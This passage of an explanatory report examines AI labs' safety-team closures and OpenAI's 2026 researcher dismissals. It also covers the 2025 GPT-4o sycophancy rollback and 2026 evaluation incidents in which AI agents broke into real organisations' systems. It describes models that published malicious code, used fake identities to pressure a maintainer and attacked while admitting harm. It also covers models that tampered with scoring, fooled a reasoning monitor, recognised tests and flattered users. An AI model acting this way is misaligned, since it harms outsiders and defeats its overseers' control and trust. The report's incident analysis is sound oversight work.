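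Anthropic had made no such promise, so it did not have to delay training and can end the delay when it chooses. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security" before training the next generation of models, but when he announced the delay he did not specify how that standard would be measured. If training starts in January, outsiders will not know whether Anthropic met the standard unless the company or its new evaluators publish the evidence.

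## OpenAI's successive safety teams, 2023 to 2026

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, closed three safety teams, put its remaining safety staff under a research executive, and divided the work of a fourth team among several leaders. It usually told reporters where the staff were going, but it does not appear to have published an account of what any of these teams achieved or failed to do. Outsiders therefore have much less to compare than they do for Anthropic's safety policy, where they can read the different versions and the reasons for most of the changes.

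### Superalignment, July 2023 to May 2024

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways for people to control AI systems much smarter than themselves (Fortune, 2025). It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power it had already secured. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the work. OpenAI said in its announcement that solving the problem would include convincing other researchers that the team had solved it. This criterion was rough, but it left the judgment to outsiders, and no later team seems to have had one as clear.

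In December 2023, the team published a paper with its first results on one part of the problem of how people might supervise superintelligent models, according to Silicon UK. The researchers had a weak model train a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training a system smarter than they are. The stronger model did better than its teacher, but not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

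In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months, moving the remaining researchers into other groups. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Fortune reported that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. John Schulman, another co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic that August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was pushing aside people who worked mainly on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

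If the report about computing power is right, Superalignment was at least partly an implementation failure, and its end isn't evidence that the research plan was wrong. Its four-year timeline would have run until July 2027.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team worked on policies to help OpenAI and the rest of society prepare for AGI, and it produced OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI progress. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced in October 2024 that he was leaving after more than six years. The Decoder's *OpenAI disbands another team focused on advanced AGI safety readiness* reports that OpenAI closed the team and moved its staff to other departments. No figures for the team's budget or size are publicly known.

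Brundage did assess the goal, writing that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either. This does not show that the team did its job badly, because one company's policy group could not have prepared the world for AGI. According to Fortune (2024), he also said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype.

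OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, a month before it closed AGI Readiness. Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, reports that the team explained the company's goals to the public and to employees, and was also meant to keep AGI in line with human interests. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description, which was about making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." Six or seven people could explain a company's goals, but it is hard to see what result would have shown whether they had met the broader aim.

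OpenAI closed the team on February 11, 2026, and called the change routine restructuring. A spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in their new roles. Josh Achiam, the team's leader, became chief futurist, with the job of studying how the world will respond to AGI. By mid-August he had left the company.

### Preparedness and the July 2026 merger

OpenAI formed the Preparedness team in late 2023 to measure whether its models could help cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to design safeguards. The team worked under OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework.

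Aleksander Mądry, the first head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to research on AI reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then announced in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete at the time that several teams shared the preparedness work and that a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group was in charge of all safety governance. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to run Preparedness in February 2026.

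These changes may have made it harder to keep track of commitments. A former employee told Obsolete, "I could never really tell what we had promised," or whether anyone had done it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the company's April 2025 update to its framework but criticized the company for quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models that had extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. A failure record, or even a changelog like Anthropic's, would have let employees and outsiders see what happened to each promise.

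In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organizations. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

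In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the report, saying "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to study AI that improves itself.

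The two accounts largely agree on who does the work but differ over whether several leaders in different groups still make up a team. In 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson had already described the work as spread across teams, so outsiders cannot know how much of a team was left to disband. If OpenAI has kept the name for a different arrangement, it has done the same thing as D.A.R.E., which kept its name when it changed its lessons.

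The work seems to have continued. In early August, OpenAI slowed development of its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a threshold the company calls critical. The framework exists to prompt decisions like this one. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the old team may have done much of the testing behind it.

### What a closure can show

An organization might close a safety team because the team's approach failed, it finished its work, it never had enough money or computing power, or its members could do the work better elsewhere. These closures look the same from outside. A company may also close a team because its leaders resigned for their own reasons and nobody is left to run it.

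| Team | Did the approach fail? | Was the work finished? | Did it lack resources? | Did the work move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Unknown; early results were mixed | No, it ended 38 months early | Probably, if the report on computing power is right | In part; both leaders left the company |
| AGI Readiness | Unknown | No; its leader thought nobody was ready | Unknown; its leader complained of limits on publishing | OpenAI reassigned the staff |
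| Mission Alignment | Unknown | Unknown; the goal had no end point | Unknown; it had six or seven people | OpenAI said the staff would do similar work |
| Preparedness | Unknown | No | Unknown | Yes, to leaders for each subject; OpenAI says the team still exists |

The best-documented answers are about where people went, since companies and reporters both have reason to mention that. A company could cover the rest in a page or two, stating what it asked the team to do, what resources it promised and supplied, what the team found, and who would continue each piece of work. Some findings might be too sensitive to publish, but the amounts of computing power promised and supplied rarely would be.

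Two governments were more open about changing an organization's purpose. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It said the center would test models for national security risks, assess foreign AI systems and work with companies on voluntary standards. Neither announcement included an assessment of the old institute's successes or failures, so the name changes do not show whether the earlier work had failed. But people who cared about bias, for instance, knew they would have to find another body to work on it.

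### The critics and the company

Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities when he resigned, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He repeated the criticism to the Financial Times in 2026. Brundage mainly complained about limits on what he could publish.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major products, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI succeeds by trial and error, releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and thought the failures were growing as AI became more capable. According to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges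 nuclear-style safeguards* (2026), he wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants.

The three critics had different jobs and left over a period of more than two years, so they are less likely to have been describing a single quarrel. But people who resign are more likely to be unhappy than people who stay, and Leike later joined Anthropic, a competitor. Robinson's argument also concerns how OpenAI releases products, which a separate safety team would not fix by itself. His argument does make careful records more important, because a company that relies on trial and error needs to keep track of its errors.

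OpenAI argues that safety work does more good next to the people who build the models. Greg Brockman, its president, said that the company needed "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development," as quoted in Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The decision to slow a model in August fits this account. But OpenAI has not named a result that would show whether integration is working. It could publish how often safety objections delay or change releases, and how long it takes to fix reported problems. If those figures got worse after July 2026, the merger would look like a mistake.

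### A central team or safety staff in every team

One argument for a central team is that somebody sees all the risks together. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and deceiving its users may be more dangerous than a specialist in either risk realizes. With a central team, outsiders also know whom to hold responsible, and staff who do not report to product managers can object to a release at less risk to their careers. NASA's safety staff lacked this protection before both shuttle accidents.

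A central safety team can also be ineffective. Engineers may treat safety as somebody else's job and send their concerns to an office that records them without acting on them, and the safety staff may know too little about the models to notice problems. The Next Web notes that many security organizations have moved specialists into the teams that build systems for this reason, and considered it an improvement. Safety staff who work alongside the builders can also change a design early, when changes are easier.

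But a company can put safety specialists in every team and still leave the final judgment to a smaller group that reports separately. OpenAI may already have this in its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety and security committee, which both still existed in October 2026, when three dismissed researchers addressed a letter to them. In The Next Web's view, senior people in the product teams now made the decisive judgments, but the framework that OpenAI published in 2025 gave the advisory group a formal role. NASA's new safety office after Challenger looked independent on an organization chart but was not in practice, so outsiders would need to know whether either OpenAI group can stop a release against the wishes of the research leadership, and whether it ever has.

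These arguments come from experience in other fields, and nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements at AI companies. OpenAI has used both, so it may have the data to begin a comparison.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated OpenAI's July security incident. Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang had helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

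OpenAI said the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the specific violations (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

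Korbak, Wang and Balesni disagree, and write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they never knowingly dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on limits on models that people cannot monitor, says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so, and she later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it to the executive within minutes.

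The letter denies that the three leaked information about OpenAI's Astra models to a news site. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information in the company's investigation concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect such details, and safety researchers can break confidentiality rules too. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to decide between the two accounts.

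One way to catch a misbehaving AI model is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Korbak had studied why this was becoming less reliable in OpenAI's Astra models, and the letter warns that the problem affects the most advanced models generally. The dispute may make the next person who finds such a problem wonder whether it is safe to discuss it with an outside expert. Psychological safety depends on what employees believe will happen to them, so even a justified dismissal can silence people who do not understand the reason for it. However, the claim that staff have become afraid comes from the three researchers, and nobody has published a survey of the people who remain.

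California law protects such employees if they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not if they go to private organizations or the press, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI. He added that the law probably should not protect disclosures to private organizations or the press, but that this did not settle whether OpenAI had acted rightly. An employee worried about a failing safeguard therefore has some protection when reporting it to a regulator, but not when reporting it to the independent evaluators who may understand it best.

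OpenAI had faced similar questions before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and another researcher over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him that it would have warned him instead of firing him if he had not written a memo about its security. A letter to OpenAI published by Senator Schatz's office pointed out that the company required its suppliers to protect employees who raise concerns, and asked whether it followed the same rules.

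The three researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI could do this without reopening their cases. With written rules, staff would know what they can share with an evaluator and who must approve the rest. Outsiders could also judge later dismissals more easily, because the company would have to point to the rule the employee had broken.

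## Published incident reports: the 2025 sycophancy rollback and the 2026 break-ins

OpenAI published little about what its safety teams had achieved, but when it withdrew a 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, it explained in some detail what went wrong and why its checks had missed the problem. In 2026 AI models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published investigations, and AISI tested one obvious remedy and reported that it failed.

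### The update that flattered users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

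In the last stage of training, OpenAI combines several signals to reward a model for answers that are, for example, correct, safe or popular. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked good by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

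The automated tests of the model's behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the staff who talk to each new model before its release said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than flattery. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the good test and user results more weight than a few testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

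The user trial's results were weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had just begun rewarding the model for pleasing users and the trial checked whether users were pleased. A model can pass such a test by flattering them. Testimony from Campbell's grateful clients was unreliable for much the same reason.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on April 29 and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It mentioned neither the testers' doubts nor the lack of a measure for sycophancy. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" and compared the second account, published on May 2, to a good postmortem of a service outage. Readers of the first account would conclude that OpenAI needed a better training signal, but the second shows that the company might have caught the problem with its existing testers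 if it had let their doubts stop the launch.

### What became of the promises

OpenAI's clearest promise was to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, and it reported such tests when it released its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. It said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6% on prompts designed to draw them out. In early measurements of real conversations, the drop was 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI also kept a smaller promise from its first account by letting users choose among several preset personalities.

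The company ran these tests on its own models, and the result depends on the prompts. AISI reported in April 2026 that the way users phrase a message affects how sycophantic a model is. The fall from 14.5% to under 6% also doesn't show what score would have stopped the launch.

Outsiders would need other evidence to check the rest of the promises.

| Promise from May 2025 | What would show that OpenAI kept it |
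|---|---|
| Hold back a launch over behavior problems, even when the numbers look good | A launch that it delayed for this reason |
| Give more weight to staff who test models by hand | A record of their objections and the answers they got |
| Let volunteers try some updates early | An early trial that users could join |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes that do so |

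The first two promises matter most because they concern the decision that went wrong, but the public can't see whether OpenAI keeps them unless it chooses to report a case. The third applies only "in some cases," so OpenAI could skip an early trial without breaking it. Customers may also make the first promise harder to keep. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI brought the older one back for paying users.

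### How models got into real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its July 30 post, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three more break-ins.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Companies run them to learn how dangerous a model could be, so they switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

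Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

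On July 28, three days after the incident began, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut the tests down within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

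Anthropic had relied largely on one safeguard, the isolation of the test environment, so a single set-up mistake left almost no other protection. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that it had needed several layers of protection, including clear limits in the instructions, a check that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a test.

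AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that models could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It also had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough," much as NASA's managers had grown used to damaged O-rings.

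### Anthropic's change of diagnosis

Anthropic first attributed the break-ins mainly to operational errors. It argued that its models had been told they were offline and had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. It was also cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that diagnosis because several experiments had changed its view. It wrote that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed."

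- Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the break-in one piece at a time. The copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the break-in, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps.
- They stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to publishing the package, it usually agreed that they might. By the time it published, it almost never did.
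- They replayed the internal research model's run from several points. It usually carried on with the attack, so its stopping in the original run may have been luck.

Anthropic now thinks the incidents showed two faults in its models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish it.

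Anthropic deserves credit for withdrawing its July diagnosis, which had suited the company because a badly configured test is easier to fix than a badly behaved product. It also added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. Staff found it while collecting records for METR, the outside evaluator, so the prospect of an independent review had already improved the record. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

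Anthropic looked for causes in its own work as well as in the model. Blaming the model can end an inquiry too soon. The company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy since April, but it admitted that its security drive had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms.

Anthropic also suspected that its training had contributed. Models learn partly from practice tasks, and some badly designed tasks reward cheating or cannot be solved without it. By the spring of 2026 Anthropic was producing tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped changing them for about a month. It found faults in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms and let flawed tasks through.

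To test its suspicion that flawed training tasks contributed to the break-ins, Anthropic trained a model on 80 tasks chosen because models could cheat on them. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own scoring more than it had before the extra training. The experiment shows that flawed tasks can cause this kind of behavior, but not that they caused the break-ins. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no definitive root cause.

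### Would the truth have stopped the attack?

If Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer only because it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, telling it the truth should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

1. They returned to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, so the researchers could change what the model had to go on by editing the summary.
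2. They made up to 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system made up the responses, so nothing the model did reached the internet.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the limits of the task.

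After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it resumed the task, it attacked anyway in every run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction worked far better than the information, but it isn't reliable enough to use alone.

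In the same replay, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people.

Anthropic got a somewhat better result when it replayed its own Mythos 5 incident. Hints that the system was real made little difference, but one unambiguous line placed directly before the model's next step stopped it from publishing the package by its original route every time, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. The line's placement may explain why it worked better than AISI's edits, which were part of a long summary. Anthropic also tried a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when three turns of its own work followed the reminder.

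That result raises doubts about one of Anthropic's remedies. In August it had asked outside testers to state the limits of the exercise in every prompt. These runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a model would have read the limits long before it reached a point where it might break them. Clear limits might still keep a model from starting on a harmful plan, which may be easier than getting it to abandon one, but neither replay tested that.

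Anthropic also ran its new monitors on the old transcripts. The ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic published this failure too, and says it is working on the monitor.

### Whether newer models are safer

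AISI then put eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke.

| Model | Company | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
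| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also raised the possibility that somebody was testing their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had improved its models or the models had recognized the test. GPT-5.5's score is less reassuring than it looks because the model mostly gave up over practical obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

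Anthropic thinks better training explains at least part of the improvement. It found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. But in its own reconstruction of the incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still misbehaved in roughly 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI's rate was 1% or less, which shows how much the result depends on the scenario.

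### Speed, independence and second thoughts

| Incident | Time before anyone noticed | From discovery to first public account | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | About two days | Two days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Up to several months | Six days for the first three | Anthropic and Irregular, then METR |
| AISI's incident | Three days | Seven days | AISI and Anthropic, with METR to follow |

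All three first accounts appeared within a week of discovery. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were incomplete in ways that favored the company, and both companies corrected them. Waiting for a full explanation would have been worse, because other companies could use the warning to check their own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI handled the uncertainty best, writing in its first report that it could not yet be certain when the model had understood that its actions were real.

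OpenAI investigated the GPT-4o update alone. AISI and Anthropic separately examined the same transcripts of the break-ins, discussed their findings and published on the same day in October. AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so neither was neutral, but each had a reason to notice the other's mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and no longer does so by default. For its own incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement that lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and lets employees share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

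### What happens to promised fixes

An incident report usually ends with a list of things to fix, but few researchers have tracked what happens to the items on these lists. Pope and Sillito (2026) did so for Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia, which publishes both its incident reports and the engineering work that follows. They collected 477 reports written between 2015 and 2024, containing 1,362 promised actions.

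Engineers completed most of the work that Pope and Sillito could trace. But 30% of the promised actions did not link to any task or code change, so readers could not tell from the report whether anyone had carried them out. Post-incident tasks had high priority, but their median completion time was more than twice that of other tasks, partly because engineers often had to investigate further before they could change anything.

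Wikimedia's faults were mostly outages, and it is unusually open, so a company that works in private might do better or worse. Earlier studies cited by Pope and Sillito suggest that fixes stall because nobody owns them, they get lost among other tasks, and organizations prefer quick repairs to work on underlying causes. OpenAI's list from May 2025 gave no owners or dates. AISI published an update on October 1, 2026, two months after its incident, describing the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

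### Reporting beyond a single organization

Aviation shows the value of sharing incident reports across an industry. In December 1974 a TWA airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

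Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began paying NASA to run a confidential reporting system. Pilots, controllers and others describe mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Because NASA can't punish anyone, people have less reason to hide an error. The reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is, since people choose what to report, but one report can reveal a hazard nobody had considered.

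Copying this for AI would be harder. Thousands of pilots fly the same aircraft, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, so readers might guess the source of an anonymous report. Employees of AI companies also have less protection, as the dispute over OpenAI's October dismissals showed. A confidential system could still collect reports of near misses that companies don't publish, particularly if the organization running it had no power to punish.

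The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and a similar public monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) instead rely largely on news reports. They are useful for finding earlier cases of a problem, but more entries may only mean more press coverage, and journalists rarely know which internal check failed. Before Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, even the two victims it had reached did not know about them, so a database built on news reports could hardly have included the break-ins.

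The law requires companies to report some incidents, mostly those involving severe harm. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include losing control of a model, if that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. The law probably did not require Anthropic to report its break-ins, because nobody was hurt and the company found no attempt to conceal evidence.

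The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, severe disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Downloading a company's user data, as Opus 4.7 did, might count as such a breach. But the Act exempts most research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which is when companies run many of these tests.

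Both laws therefore leave out many of the near misses that aviation's system was built to collect. A rule could instead apply whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside system, whether or not anyone is harmed. Unauthorized access would be easier to judge than the risk of catastrophe, and the rule would have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents.

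## Defining, recording and publishing the failure of a safety approach

The table compares the nine cases by whether anyone set a success criterion in advance, who judged the result, what record they kept, what they made public and what changed.

| Case | Criterion set in advance | Who judged | Record kept | Made public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.A.R.E. | A clear aim, but no required effect | Mostly outside researchers | Outsiders' studies | Yes, against D.A.R.E.'s early resistance | New lessons under the old name |
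| No Lean Season | Six primary outcomes, but no result that would close it | Researchers, including the program's inventor | Trial registry, results, possible explanations | Results and closure | Loans revised, then ended |
| Heart-disease trials | A registered primary outcome, from about 2000 | The trial teams | Public registry | Nearly all large trials | Far fewer successes |
| NASA's shuttles | Design rules, but no amount of damage that would stop flights | Managers, then outside boards | Damage reports that nobody combined | Full investigations | A new joint, and a safety office without authority |
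| Redwood's injury filter | "Never" describe an injury | The team, then critics | Scores and suspected mistakes | An upbeat account, then a correction | Simpler tasks, then the work stopped |
| DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | Beat or nearly match a simple baseline | The team | Scores and possible explanations | Yes | Lower priority |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Thresholds, with the higher levels undefined | Anthropic | Every version, with a changelog | Old text, new text and reasons | Pause commitment dropped |
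| OpenAI's safety teams | Rough for one team, unclear for the others | OpenAI's leaders | None that outsiders can see | Where the staff went | Teams closed or merged |
| The flattering update and the break-ins | No test for the faults that appeared | The companies, AISI and METR | Transcripts and timelines | Detailed reports, some later corrected | New tests, monitors and limits on internet access |

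Verdicts were clearest when researchers chose the measure before seeing the results, as they did for the Bangladesh loans, the later heart-disease trials and DeepMind's test. Evidence Action and Anthropic also said in advance how they would respond to a bad result. But Evidence Action did not define how small an effect would count as failure, and Anthropic dropped its promise before it applied.

In Bangladesh, at DeepMind and in the Akron drug-education trial, people with a stake in a method reported that it fell short. At Redwood, OpenAI and Anthropic, however, the first public account made the organization look better than a later one did. Publishing is also not enough, since NASA forgot a lesson that had been published.

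The nine cases are not a fair sample. Each left enough documents for outsiders to study, and organizations that hide their failures leave few, so silence about failure is probably more common than the table suggests.

### Define failure before the test

Heart-disease researchers reported far fewer successes once they had to name a primary outcome, although other things changed in the same years. AI researchers have at least as much freedom to choose a flattering measure. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list several choices that can make a new machine-learning method look better, including the datasets, settings and random numbers used in training. They also cite an analysis of Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model, in which some winners' margins were smaller than the noise in the scoring.

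Suppose a company sells an AI agent that carries out tasks on a computer. In tests, the agent takes a forbidden action, such as deleting files the user told it to keep, in 4% of scenarios. The safety team believes a new kind of training will bring this under 1%. Before training starts, the team writes down that it will test the trained model on 2,000 scenarios the model has never seen. The training will count as a success only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the violation rate lies under 1%.

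| Violations in 2,000 scenarios | Observed rate | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.55% | 0.31% to 0.98% | Success |
| 12 | 0.60% | 0.34% to 1.05% | Inconclusive |
| 36 | 1.80% | 1.30% to 2.48% | Target missed, although the rate more than halved |

These intervals come from the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions. The line between 11 and 12 may look arbitrary, since one extra violation is very weak evidence about the model, but any line will have close calls. The team should draw it before the test, because afterward it will be tempted to put the line just above its own result. With 12 violations, the team can't yet conclude that the training failed. It needs more data, which it should collect under a new written plan rather than by repeating the test until the model passes. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a single test would pass about 2% of the time, and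 at least one of five tests would pass about 10% of the time.

With 36 violations, the whole interval is above 1%, so the training failed by the team's own definition. The training may still be worth keeping. If the untrained model commits about 80 violations on the same scenarios, the improvement is far too large to be chance. An announcement that the company had "cut forbidden actions by more than half" would be true, but it would leave out that the team had expected to do much better.

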